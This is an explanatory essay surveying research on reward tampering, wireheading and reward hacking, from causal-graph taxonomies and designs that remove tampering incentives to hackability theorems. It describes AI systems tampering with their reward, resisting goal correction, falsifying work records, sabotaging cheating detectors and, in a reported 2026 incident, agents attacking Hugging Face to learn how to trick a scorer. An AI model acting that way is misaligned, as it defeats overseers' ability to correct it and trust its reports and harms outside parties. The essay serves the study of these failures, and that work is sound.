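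The cleaning robot that looks away from dirt has a working camera, and every image is accurate. Its reward function is misspecified because it rewards the robot for seeing no dirt, while the designers wanted the dirt gone. Everitt and Hutter therefore list the observations as misleading rather than corrupted. The difference between the two can be small, however. The robot could also park against a wall, close its lens cap or cut the camera's cable, and it would receive the same reward each time.

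Everitt and Hutter class Ring and Orseau's delusion box as observation corruption, although the box also controls the reward signal if the reward is one of the agent's inputs. It can also count as misspecification, since an agent whose utility function scores only observations can use the box to produce exactly the observations that score highest. Bill Hibbard proposed scoring the agent's internal model of the world instead. In their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter reply that some utility functions of this kind favour self-delusion directly, so the change doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid it. With a learning reward model, as long as the agent doesn't also control the training data, people outside the box can send data that lower the reward the agent gets inside it. The agent then has to do something useful or find a new way to fool the model.

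In the threatened owner example, a household robot takes a collection of vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever its owner gives less than the maximum reward. The owner gives reward with a remote control that responds only to their fingerprint, the signal is encrypted, and the owner sees exactly what is happening. Everitt and Hutter say the owner is a misspecified reward function, because people under threat don't reward what they value. That is right if the function always included the owner's tendency to yield to threats. If the function is the owner's honest grading, the threat has corrupted it. The second reading seems closer to how most people would describe extortion.

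A robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor a leading question about which to make, worded so that the answer is almost certain to be "paper clips". The reward model takes the answer as evidence of a preference. Everitt and Hutter treat the data as misleading, because a better model would have accounted for the fact that the question allowed only one plausible answer. The reward model is therefore misspecified, but the robot's choice of words also shaped the data. Unlike the city AI, which forges its votes, the robot gets a real answer from a real person. That distinction would become hard to defend if the question put enough pressure on the supervisor.

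### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* replaces the list of nodes with two kinds of tampering. It gives the reward function and the observation function parameters that can change over time:

$$r_t=R(o_t;\Theta^R_t),\qquad o_t=O(s_t;\Theta^O_t)$$

Reward-function tampering concerns $\Theta^R_t$. Designers assume certain conditions under which the implemented function will match, or come to match, the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. In the paper's example, an agent moves around a small grid of rocks and diamonds, and the reward function wrongly rewards it for rocks until it passes a user who corrects the function. An agent that avoids the user is tampering, even though it never alters the program. Reward-function tampering also includes changes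 to the program's output and to the feedback used to train it.

Input tampering concerns $\Theta^O_t$, the relationship between what matters for the task and what the reward function receives. The agent tampers if it pushes this relationship outside its "intended range of variation". Turning its head also changes the relationship, but designers usually permit that. Holding a picture in front of the camera is tampering because the image no longer depends on the parts of the world that matter for the task, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it.

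This makes the cleaning robot easier to judge if someone can state the intended range. Looking away from dirt is tampering if the designers assumed the robot would scan the whole room, but not if they meant it to look around freely. The definition is exact only once someone has specified the permitted values, and the five arguable cases are mostly disputes about what those values are.

A definition based on the states alone cannot avoid this. If the analyst treats the pair $x=(s,\Theta^O)$ as the state, the observation is $O'(x)=O(s;\Theta^O)$, where $O'$ never changes, and taping a picture to the lens is just a move to another state. The paper acknowledges the same point for reward functions, noting that one cannot tell from a standard MDP whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. The title of Stuart Armstrong's *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019) suggests a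 similar conclusion.

The two reports classify one example differently, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination. Everitt and Hutter classed this in 2018 as a misspecified observation function, since the bug was there from the start. The later paper lists it as input tampering. It is also unclear whether input tampering counts as gaming, since the later paper first separates tampering from gaming but then describes input tampering as a type of gaming.

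### Six entry points for wireheading

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) builds on Everitt and Hutter's graphs but considers only a reward function fixed in advance. It separates each signal from the function that produces it, and adds the agent's beliefs. A reward based on beliefs is meant to stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt, because doing so gives it no reason to believe the dirt is gone. But a robot that can edit its own memory could insert whichever belief yields the most reward, or replace the routine that updates its beliefs.

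| What the agent changes | Majha and colleagues | *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Entry point 1 | Reward-function tampering |
| Reward function | Entry point 2 | Reward-function tampering |
| Observation | Entry point 3 | Input tampering |
| Observation function | Entry point 4 | Input tampering |
| Belief | Entry point 5 | Treated with belief-based rewards |
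| Rule for updating beliefs | Entry point 6 | Treated with belief-based rewards |
| Human feedback | Outside the model | Reward-function tampering |

*Clarifying wireheading terminology* also distinguishes problems of partial observation from problems of embeddedness, which arise only when the agent is part of its environment. Under this distinction, an agent needs only a limited view to look away from dirt, but it can edit a stored reward only if it can modify its own memory.

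Majha and colleagues simulated the first four entry points. They extended Aslanides's *AIXIjs* (2017), a demonstration program in which an agent explores a grid and can step on a tile that sets its reward to about $10^{16}$. They added tiles that replace the reward function, the observations or the observation function. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tiles, while weaker ones sometimes missed them. Because the experimenters built these tiles into the grid, the simulations illustrate the graphs but give little evidence about which entry points a real system would find.

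Majha and colleagues define a wirehead-vulnerable agent by comparing the policies of an agent whose actions affect only the state with those of an agent that can also affect the other nodes. The second agent is vulnerable if the two sets of policies differ in every environment that allows for a difference. The difference does not have to be harmful. A robot that wipes a dirty camera lens changes its observation function, which the first agent cannot do. Majha and colleagues admit that their definition may wrongly include such improvements. The 2021 definition handles them better because a clean lens is within the intended range.

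They also conjecture that wireheading and specification gaming (exploiting flaws in the reward function) are the only two kinds of misalignment. Accidents are a problem for this view. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that damages its own reward function by mistake while improving itself, without exploiting anything. An agent can also learn a wrong goal from a correct reward. The distinction is still useful in practice. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* argues that the two need fundamentally different remedies, since preventing wireheading requires an architecture in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

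### Which node was at stake at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* concludes that the attack seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, and less by stealing answers. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents' most common reason, according to their written reasoning, was to learn about the scorer so they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and credentials.

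The agents' wider efforts to cheat involved three nodes. They tried to alter the software they were meant to test, which is part of the state, and the records of their own work, which they expected the scorer to read as input. They also looked for ways to interfere with the scorer, which acts as the reward function. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts, and the agents carried it out mainly to get information. Learning how a reward function works does not change it, so by the two-question test this was at most preparation for corruption. The agents harmed Hugging Face through the arrow from action to state, which is the intended one in the graph.

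The agents also assumed that the scorer would check their records to see how they had found an answer, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented this check. The agents falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, all on a small scale. If Wijk and colleagues are right about the check, those changes could not have affected the score, because the graph of the actual test has no arrow from the records to the score.

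The case for misspecification is stronger. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and without the check, the scorer would have passed a correct answer however an agent obtained it. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found another flaw, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026). An agent that admitted failure got the same failing mark as one caught cheating, so trying to cheat could not lower the score of an agent with an impossible task. OpenAI discusses the incident's lessons under reward hacking, which fits this reading. But the runs were evaluations, so the scorer's output was a grade and may not have been a reward that the agents received or learned from.

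## When an agent gains by corrupting its reward, and designs that remove the gain

A causal graph shows where an agent could interfere with its reward, but whether a capable agent would try depends on what it maximises and how it interprets its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards would probably interfere, because it can never separate the reward signal from what the signal represents.

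### An ambiguity that no observation removes

Suppose the robot with the three rooms has an accurate sensor and has earned 0.8 per step in the kitchen and 0.2 in the hall. Two hypotheses fit this record. The distal hypothesis is that reward depends on the work the robot does, and the proximal hypothesis is that it depends on the number the sensor sends. Their predictions differ only for the case where the robot fixes the reading at 1. The distal hypothesis then predicts no gain, and the proximal hypothesis predicts a reward of 1. No observation can refute the proximal hypothesis, because every reward the robot has received was a number the sensor sent.

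Cohen and colleagues need six assumptions to get from this ambiguity to an agent that takes control of its reward.

The argument depends on the agent thinking of the proximal hypothesis, and therefore on the assumption that an advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does. A critic can answer that a trained agent may not be pursuing reward (a separate dispute) and would then have no reason to wonder where reward comes from. But an agent that must master one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each, has to guess what earns points, test the guess and act on the result. This is hard to distinguish from pursuing reward.

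The agent also has to rationally weigh the benefits and drawbacks of learning. Some agents are designed not to, such as quantilisers and agents that assume the worst about unfamiliar actions. These designs are exceptions, but they may limit what the agent can achieve, since it is hard to be very competent while making poor choices about what to learn.

The agent must also not start with a strong bias against the proximal hypothesis. A program that has only ever seen chess positions seems likely to have this bias, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis for it than a world containing a computer whose memory records the wins. An agent that does useful work in the real world probably already models computers and sensors, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

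Testing the two hypotheses has to be cheap. For the robot, one step of tampering costs at most 0.8 if the distal hypothesis is right, and gains 0.2 on every step from then on if the proximal one is. If $p$ is the probability it gives the proximal hypothesis, the test is worthwhile when

$$p\cdot\frac{0.2}{1-\gamma}>(1-p)\cdot 0.8$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, this requires $p$ above about 0.29. With 0.99 it requires only 0.04, and a robot that considers only the present step needs 0.8. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from Cohen and colleagues.) A good objection is that designers can make the agent short-sighted, but many people will want agents that plan ahead.

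For an agent to gain by seizing its reward, some way of seizing it must exist. Designers could try to secure the reward channel, but Cohen and colleagues assume that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Sealing the agent and its operator in a room until the episode ends might provide such an argument, but few developers would accept the inconvenience without a specific reason.

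Finally, the argument assumes that the agent can defeat the people who would try to stop it. It applies only to agents this capable, so doubting that one will ever exist does not refute it.

The ambiguity is hard to dispute. But the argument depends more on its assumptions about bias and the pursuit of reward than on the formal result, and neither assumption follows from that result. The argument for catastrophe needs further support, because a robot whose reading is fixed at 1 can gain only by making it less likely that someone resets the reading. The harm depends on how much the robot has to take from people to make a reset unlikely enough. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary for general readers, is much less guarded and concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would likely be incompatible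 with human survival.

### Maximising the signal or the current score

The argument concerns an agent that has to infer its goal from its rewards. If designers can give the agent the reward function itself, the agent has nothing to infer. Everitt and Hutter use this in a design they call simulation optimisation, and they contrast two utility functions:

$$\tilde u^{\mathrm{RL}}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k,\qquad \tilde u^{\mathrm{SO}}_t=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k\tilde R_t(ao_{1:k})$$

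The first adds up the reward signals $r_k$ that the agent receives. The second uses $\tilde R_t$, the agent's reward function at the current time $t$, to score a predicted sequence of actions and observations, $ao_{1:k}$.

Signals lie between 0 and 1, so a history in which every signal is 1 gets the highest possible score on the first function, regardless of how the signals came to be 1. Everitt and Hutter point out that this is why the common suggestion to punish tampering through the reward function fails, since an agent that can replace the function can replace the punishment with it.

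In the second function, later signals and later reward functions don't appear at all, and no action can change the function the agent already has. Give the robot a camera and a correct reward program, and compare four plans by their score per step:

| Plan | Reward signal | Score from the current program | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fix the signal at 1 and stand in the shower | 1 | 0 | 0 |
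| Install a program that always gives 1 and stand in the shower | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tape a picture of the kitchen over the lens and stand in the shower | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The current program removes the gain from the second and third plans. The robot can still gain from the picture, because the program scores what the camera shows. If a typing error made the program give 1 to the shower, the robot would also still go there.

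Removing the gain is weaker than creating a loss. A robot that works in the kitchen and also fixes its signal at 1 scores 0.8 on the second function, the same as if it had left the signal alone. (Everitt and Hutter's theorem says that a history of maximal signals is best for the second function only if the current program also gives it 1 throughout. This example breaks the theorem as stated, since the program never gives more than 0.8. It holds when some history can earn 1 at every step.)

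Simulation optimisation needs an agent that predicts the future in one step and scores the prediction in another. Agents that learn only how much reward to expect from each action combine these steps, and in 2018 Everitt and Hutter knew of no way to separate them.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* offers two remedies for an agent that tapes a picture over its lens. In one, the reward function sees the whole history of actions and observations, so it can stop giving reward once the agent departs from a policy that does the task, for example by taping up the picture. Such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy does the task reliably, but designers who could write it could usually just program the policy.

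The more practical remedy bases the reward on the robot's beliefs about the world, which the robot needs to keep accurate in order to plan. However, these beliefs are difficult to interpret. One version of the robot's predictive model might encode 90 percent confidence that it is in the kitchen as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

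### Planning for a change of goal

An agent that scores the future by its current reward function still has to decide what to assume about its own later behaviour. Everitt and Hutter distinguish two ways of computing the value of a policy $\pi$ from the agent's beliefs $\xi$:

$$V^{\mathrm{CA}}=\mathbb E_\xi[\tilde u\mid \mathrm{do}(\pi_t=\pi)],\qquad V^{\mathrm{CU}}=\mathbb E_\xi[\tilde u\mid \mathrm{do}(\pi_{t:\infty}=\pi)]$$

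The self-corruption aware agent (CA) considers what happens if it adopts policy $\pi$ now and something later changes that policy, while the unaware agent (CU) plans as if it would follow $\pi$ forever.

In the robot example, the shortest route to the kitchen passes through a shower whose water rewires the robot's goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the kitchen by this route is worth 8, and a detour that takes one step longer is worth 7.2. The unaware robot values the shortcut at 8 and takes it, even if it knows exactly what the water does, because it calculates as if its policy will not change. The aware robot expects to end up standing in the shower, so it values the shortcut at 0 and makes the detour.

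The same foresight makes the aware robot hard to correct. Suppose the designers realise they swapped the two rooms' rewards, and plan to change the program so that the hall earns 0.8 and the kitchen 0.2. Judged by its present program, the robot would earn 0.6 less per step after the change, so it gains by preventing the change, whereas the unaware robot gains nothing by resisting.

The unaware robot has other drawbacks. It won't guard its program against hackers or take care not to damage it, and it has no incentive to improve itself, because it ignores how that would affect its later decisions. If it builds helper robots, a correction to the main robot may not reach them. Everitt and Hutter add that an aware agent resists becoming unaware but an unaware agent doesn't resist becoming aware, which matters to anyone combining the two designs.

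Awareness protects only the objective that the agent maximises. If that objective is the sum of its reward signals, an aware agent will preserve it but still favour a new reward function that produces higher signals. Awareness therefore helps to protect the reward function only when combined with simulation optimisation.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* states the conditions these claims require. The reward function must be private, so that changing it affects the world only through the agent's later actions. Otherwise an agent might rewrite its goal to convince others that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not future versions of itself. For an aware agent, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

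### Direct and indirect incentives to corrupt the data

When an agent learns its reward function from people while it works, simulation optimisation still protects the reward model and its output, but not the data used to train the model.

Everitt and Hutter call an agent's incentive to corrupt these data "direct" if the agent prefers a corrupting policy because the false data raise its score. They test for this by comparing two policies that differ only in the data and produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, whatever the environment and true reward. The agent has a direct incentive if it values the two policies differently, in either direction, so an agent that strictly preferred honest data would also qualify. Every other reason for choosing a corrupting policy counts as indirect.

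Suppose an action happens to insert a record that the same action will earn 1 next time. An agent that takes this action once then has a reason to take it again, and may repeat it forever without ever planning to deceive the reward model. Decoupled feedback can break this loop because the agent also receives reports about the action while in other situations. But an action that overwrites enough of those reports would restart the loop.

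### Five ways to use the data

The designs differ in which data the reward model, written RP for "reward predictor", uses when it scores a predicted future. Let $d_{<t}$ be the data already received and $d_{t:k}$ the data the agent expects under its plan. The stationary, dynamic and counterfactual reward functions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\tilde R^{\mathrm{stat}}_t&=\mathrm{RP}_t(ao_{1:k}\mid d_{<t})\\
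\tilde R^{\mathrm{dyn}}_t&=\mathrm{RP}_t(ao_{1:k}\mid d_{<t}\,d_{t:k})\\
\tilde R^{\mathrm{count}}_t&=\sum_{\tilde d_{1:k}}\xi'\big(\tilde d_{1:k}\mid \mathrm{do}(\pi_1=\pi^{\mathrm{default}})\big)\,\mathrm{RP}_t(ao_{1:k}\mid \tilde d_{1:k})
\end{aligned}
$$

In the last one, $\xi'$ is the agent's belief given the entire actual history, and $\tilde d$ is the data it would have received under a fixed default policy.

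To compare them, let the robot know that the kitchen is worth 0.8, and give an even chance to the shower being worth 1 or 0. A person can settle the matter by writing the answer on a slip of paper, but the robot can also write slips. Asking takes no time. The table gives the score per step that each design assigns to three plans. (The example is not Everitt and Hutter's.)

| Design | Stay in the kitchen | Ask, then go to the better room | Forge a slip that says 1, then shower |
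|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Dynamic, with a model that trusts every slip | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Integrated Bayesian | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual, with a default policy that asks | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The stationary function ignores future slips, so the robot gains nothing by forging one. It also gains nothing from honest answers, so it has no reason to ask for them, and it doesn't foresee being corrected. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that knows people disapprove of stealing but has a reward model that hasn't learned this yet. The agent steals until later data correct the reward model. Each new slip can also change the agent's goal, so its plans are inconsistent over time, and it may abandon later what it plans now. A self-corruption aware agent would try to prevent this by stopping the slips, perhaps by incapacitating the person who writes them. Everitt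 and Hutter therefore recommend the stationary function only for unaware agents.

The dynamic function accounts for future corrections, which makes plans consistent and gives honest questions a value of 0.9. With a trusting model, forgery has an even higher value.

An integrated Bayesian agent removes that advantage by making the reward model part of the agent's own beliefs:

$$\mathrm{RP}^{\xi}_t(ao_{1:k}\mid d_{1:k})=\sum_{\dot R}\xi(\dot R\mid aod_{1:k})\,\dot R(ao_{1:k})$$

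It averages over possible true reward functions $\dot R$, weighted by their probability given the actions, observations and data. The robot knows that it wrote the slip and would have written the same thing whatever the shower was worth, so the probability stays at one half. More generally, a Bayesian agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, because its current beliefs already account for the evidence it expects. It can still gain by learning, which is why an honest question gets 0.9.

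Full Bayesian reasoning is usually intractable. The designers also have to specify how slips relate to the true reward, since the agent never observes the true reward and can't learn the relation from experience. If they get it wrong, the robot may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Seeking information can also lead an agent to cause harm. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* mentions an agent that forcibly interrogates its user.

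The corruption test keeps the reward model separate, with its own beliefs $\hat\xi$, and restricts which policies the agent may consider. It allows a policy only if, for every possible reward function $\dot R$,

$$\hat\xi(\dot R\mid aod_{<t})=\mathbb E_\xi\big[\hat\xi(\dot R\mid aod_{1:k})\mid aod_{<t},\,\mathrm{do}(\pi_t=\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the model's current belief, and the right side is the belief the agent expects it to have later. An honest question passes because the model is equally likely to end up certain of 1 or certain of 0, which averages to one half. A forged slip fails because it pushes the expected belief to 1.

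The test can also reject an honest question. If the robot has overheard a conversation and is 90 percent sure that the answer will be 0, it expects the model's belief that the shower is valuable to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, so asking fails the test. Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected belief after an action with the expected belief under a default policy, rather than with the current belief. This helps if the default policy also asks.

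Averaging has a worse problem. The robot could toss a coin, then either forge a 1 and shower or forge a 0 and work in the kitchen. The model's average belief stays at one half, so the policy passes the test. It scores 0.9, while the same coin toss without the slips would score 0.65. Everitt and Hutter's theorem avoids this by relying on a stricter condition than the test in their main text, one that must hold separately for each sequence of actions and observations. But because the robot's choice of room reveals what the slip said, that condition also rules out asking and then acting on the answer, which is much of the reason for learning.

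The counterfactual function uses what the slips would have said if the robot had followed the default policy. Forging a slip doesn't change that, and the reward model needn't be Bayesian. However, the agent has to simulate a second history and retrain the reward model on it, which takes a lot of computation. The result also depends on the default policy. If the robot would never ask about showers under that policy, a real answer about showers has no effect. Everitt and Hutter suggest a random policy or one that seeks knowledge, while *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* recommends one that influences the user as little as possible. Seeking knowledge and limiting influence conflict when the most informative policy is also the most intrusive.

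### The later names, and one grid

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* keeps most of these designs under new names and uses reasoning to assess how they would behave on a grid of rocks and diamonds. On this grid, the user who corrects the faulty reward for rocks stands in the agent's way, and the agent can also alter the reward function itself.

| Everitt and Hutter, 2018 | Later name | Optimal behaviour on the grid |
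|---|---|---|
| Reward-signal maximiser | Standard RL agent | Makes rocks and diamonds both count, and collects both |
| Simulation optimisation, aware | TI-considering current-RF optimisation | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Simulation optimisation, unaware | TI-ignoring current-RF optimisation | Crosses the user's tile and collects diamonds |
| Integrated Bayesian predictor | Direct learning | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
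| Counterfactual reward function | Counterfactual RF | Works out what the user would have said, and collects diamonds |

Optimisation that ignores time inconsistency (TI-ignoring optimisation) includes the case of an unaware agent with a stationary reward function. The concept closest to the corruption test is "uninfluenceable" learning, in which the agent's actions can't change the reward function it expects to learn. Direct learning and the counterfactual design both achieve this.

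The TI-ignoring agent's success is partly luck, since it doesn't seek the user out. If the user had stood in a far corner, it would have collected rocks. The paper suggests combining this design with a learning one, so that the agent plans for corrections but is indifferent to someone switching off the learning process. These designs remove incentives to tamper but leave open how to specify a good reward function.

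### Training without a gain from tampering

These results are about ideal planners. To test trained agents, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a simulated three-dimensional world that builds on the corrupt reward MDP. Feedback in this world passes through movable blocks, so an agent can change its feedback by pushing them.

In the companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues let the agent take one action $a$ and ask for approval of another, $a'$, drawn independently from the same policy. Suppose tampering through $a$ adds $c(a)$ to whatever approval comes back. Its average contribution to the learning update is

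$$\mathbb E\big[c(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a'\mid s)\big]=\mathbb E[c(a)]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi(a'\mid s)\big]=0$$

The second factor is zero for any policy because probabilities sum to 1. In ordinary training, $a'$ and $a$ are the same action, so the expectation doesn't split and learning favours actions that inflate the feedback. In REALab, standard agents learned to tamper, while agents with decoupled approval learned the intended task. The cancellation fails if tampering can raise approval for some queries more than others, as a persuasive lie to the supervisor might.

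Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) remove a different part of the gain with *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). The agent maximises only the feedback on its current step, so it gains nothing by setting up a trick now to collect reward later. That feedback includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later.

In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy, and MONA did not. In a gridworld experiment, the designers wanted the agent to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box in the hole. Ordinary agents learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, while MONA agents pushed in one. However, a MONA agent won't find good long plans if the overseer can't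 see the value of their early steps. It can also still gain from a trick that raises its reward within a single step.

### From flattery to altering the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models that had learned to game other tasks would generalise to tampering with their reward. They trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist that recorded whether the work was done. They then gave the models a task they had never trained on, in which they had access to the code that set their reward.

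Models trained on the whole series altered their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and in 7 of those they also tried to hide it. A model trained only to be helpful never altered its reward in 100,000 trials, so the difference isn't due to chance. Training the models not to flatter reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. Because the researchers designed the series to encourage this kind of generalisation, the study shows that it can happen but gives little indication of how often it would in ordinary training.

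MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and in 12 percent of trials it also tried to sabotage code meant to detect such cheating, although nobody had rewarded sabotage. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there sharply reduced the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour, although the model kept cheating. Phi-4-mini's far higher tampering rate is not comparable, because that model's training rewarded the tampering itself.

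## Reward hacking defined as a relation between a proxy and the true reward

The CoastRunners boat raised its score without interfering with the scoring, so a definition of reward hacking that covers the boat can't depend on tampering. The definition of Skalse and colleagues uses only two reward functions and a set of policies $\Pi$. A proxy $\hat R$ and the true reward $\dot R$ are hackable on $\Pi$ if it contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

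$$J_{\hat R}(\pi')>J_{\hat R}(\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\dot R}(\pi')<J_{\dot R}(\pi)$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. The pair is unhackable if no such change exists.

A robot that moves from the kitchen to the shower with the stuck sensor gains 0.2 of observed reward per step and loses 0.8 of true reward, so the sensor is hackable. If someone locks the shower, the robot can only divide its time between the kitchen and the hall. The sensor is correct in both, so the observed and true returns always rise and fall together, which makes the sensor unhackable.

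The definition requires only that the two policies exist, not that training would lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues defend this caution because nobody can predict which policies a learning algorithm will pass through. The definition is also symmetric, so behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return counts against a proxy just as much as the reverse. They admit that this is odd, since a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

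### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Their main theorem concerns policy sets that contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must be equivalent, which means they rank all the policies in the same order, unless at least one of them is trivial and gives every policy the same value.

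The linearity of value in state visits forces this. Let $d$ be the change in the occupancy measure when the agent changes its policy. The two returns then change by the inner products $\langle\hat R,d\rangle$ and $\langle\dot R,d\rangle$. An open set of policies lets the agent move a little way in every direction that the environment allows at all. Let $\hat r$ and $\dot r$ be the parts of the two rewards that lie along those directions, scaled to length 1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. If the agent moves a small distance along $d=\hat r-\dot r$, the returns change in proportion to

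$$\langle\hat r,d\rangle=1-\cos\theta,\qquad \langle\dot r,d\rangle=-(1-\cos\theta)$$

The proxy return rises and the true return falls unless $\theta=0$. When $\theta=0$, the proxy return is a positive multiple of the true return plus a constant, so the two rewards are equivalent.

A sensor can therefore rank every room correctly and still be hackable, much as a proxy could pass the ranking test in *ARCANE* and still get a gamble wrong. If the sensor reads 0.1 in the shower and is right elsewhere, the hall has both a sensor reading and a true reward of 0.2. A 20 percent chance of the kitchen and an 80 percent chance of the shower has an expected sensor reading of 0.24 but an expected true reward of only 0.16, so an agent maximizing the sensor reading would choose this gamble over the hall, even though the hall has the higher true reward.

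Restricting the policies to those that score close to the maximum, or to those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't avoid the theorem, because both sets still contain open sets. The paper's abstract states the theorem more loosely, saying that two rewards can be unhackable on all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeats this version. This version leaves out equivalent rewards, such as the true reward multiplied by ten.

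### Finite policy sets and simplifications

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with finitely many policies, such as one that can't randomise. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their proof treats the reward as a direction in the space of visit counts and rotates it gradually until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. The two policies tie at that point, which doesn't contradict their original order.

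*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the proof also requires that the policies' occupancy measures don't all lie on one line. For example, if the robot can only choose the kitchen or the hall, any non-trivial reward prefers one of them. A non-trivial proxy is then equivalent to the true reward if it prefers the same room and hackable if it doesn't, so no such proxy is both unhackable and different from the true reward in how it ranks the rooms.

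A proxy is a "simplification" of the true reward if it never reverses a true preference, keeps true ties as ties, and turns at least one strict preference into a tie. A reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere is a simplification of the robot's true reward if the robot must pick one room for certain. It remains one if the robot may also randomize between the hall and the shower, but not if it can also randomize over the kitchen. In that case, a mixture with a 20 percent chance of the kitchen and an 80 percent chance of the shower gets 0.2 from the proxy, while the hall gets 0, although the hall's true reward is higher than the mixture's.

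Leaving things out of a reward is therefore riskier than it seems. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. The designers can safely omit the kitchen from the proxy. If they also omit the bedroom, cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true reward is lower. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy of 1 per room is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the last is worth 3, because that room alone is then worth more than the other two together.

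*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same test to an agent whose reward is correct but whose predictions are wrong. If the robot's map swaps the doors to the kitchen and the shower, a robot trying to reach the kitchen will choose the door to the shower. The paper calls the map and the real layout "exploitable" because they rank two policies in opposite orders. On large policy sets, exploitation is almost as hard to avoid as hacking, and even a finite policy set doesn't guarantee that a wrong but harmless map exists.

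### The objection that the definition condemns too much

Almost every proxy is hackable, so a designer learns little from knowing that a particular one is. The sensor that reads 0.1 in the shower is hackable, for example, yet a robot that maximises its readings correctly goes to the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They suggest ignoring reversals that lose less than $\varepsilon$ of true reward, or weighting reversals by how likely they are to occur in training. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the sensor that reads 0.1 in the shower passes and the stuck sensor still fails. But they also conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized", which is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem shows that a bad policy change exists, but the safety of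 optimising a proxy depends on whether the optimiser makes that change and how much true reward is lost.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, raise two more objections to the definition. If a designer rewards the exact opposite of what they want, the definition counts this as reward hacking because the true return falls as the proxy return rises, but few people would call it that, since the reward was never a reasonable proxy. The definition also sets no threshold for how bad the result must be, so it treats a mediocre outcome like a terrible one.

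### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track their goal in behaviour they can imagine. Average speed, for example, is a fair measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. So they start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation $\rho$ over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

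$$J_{\dot R}(\pi)<J_{\dot R}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

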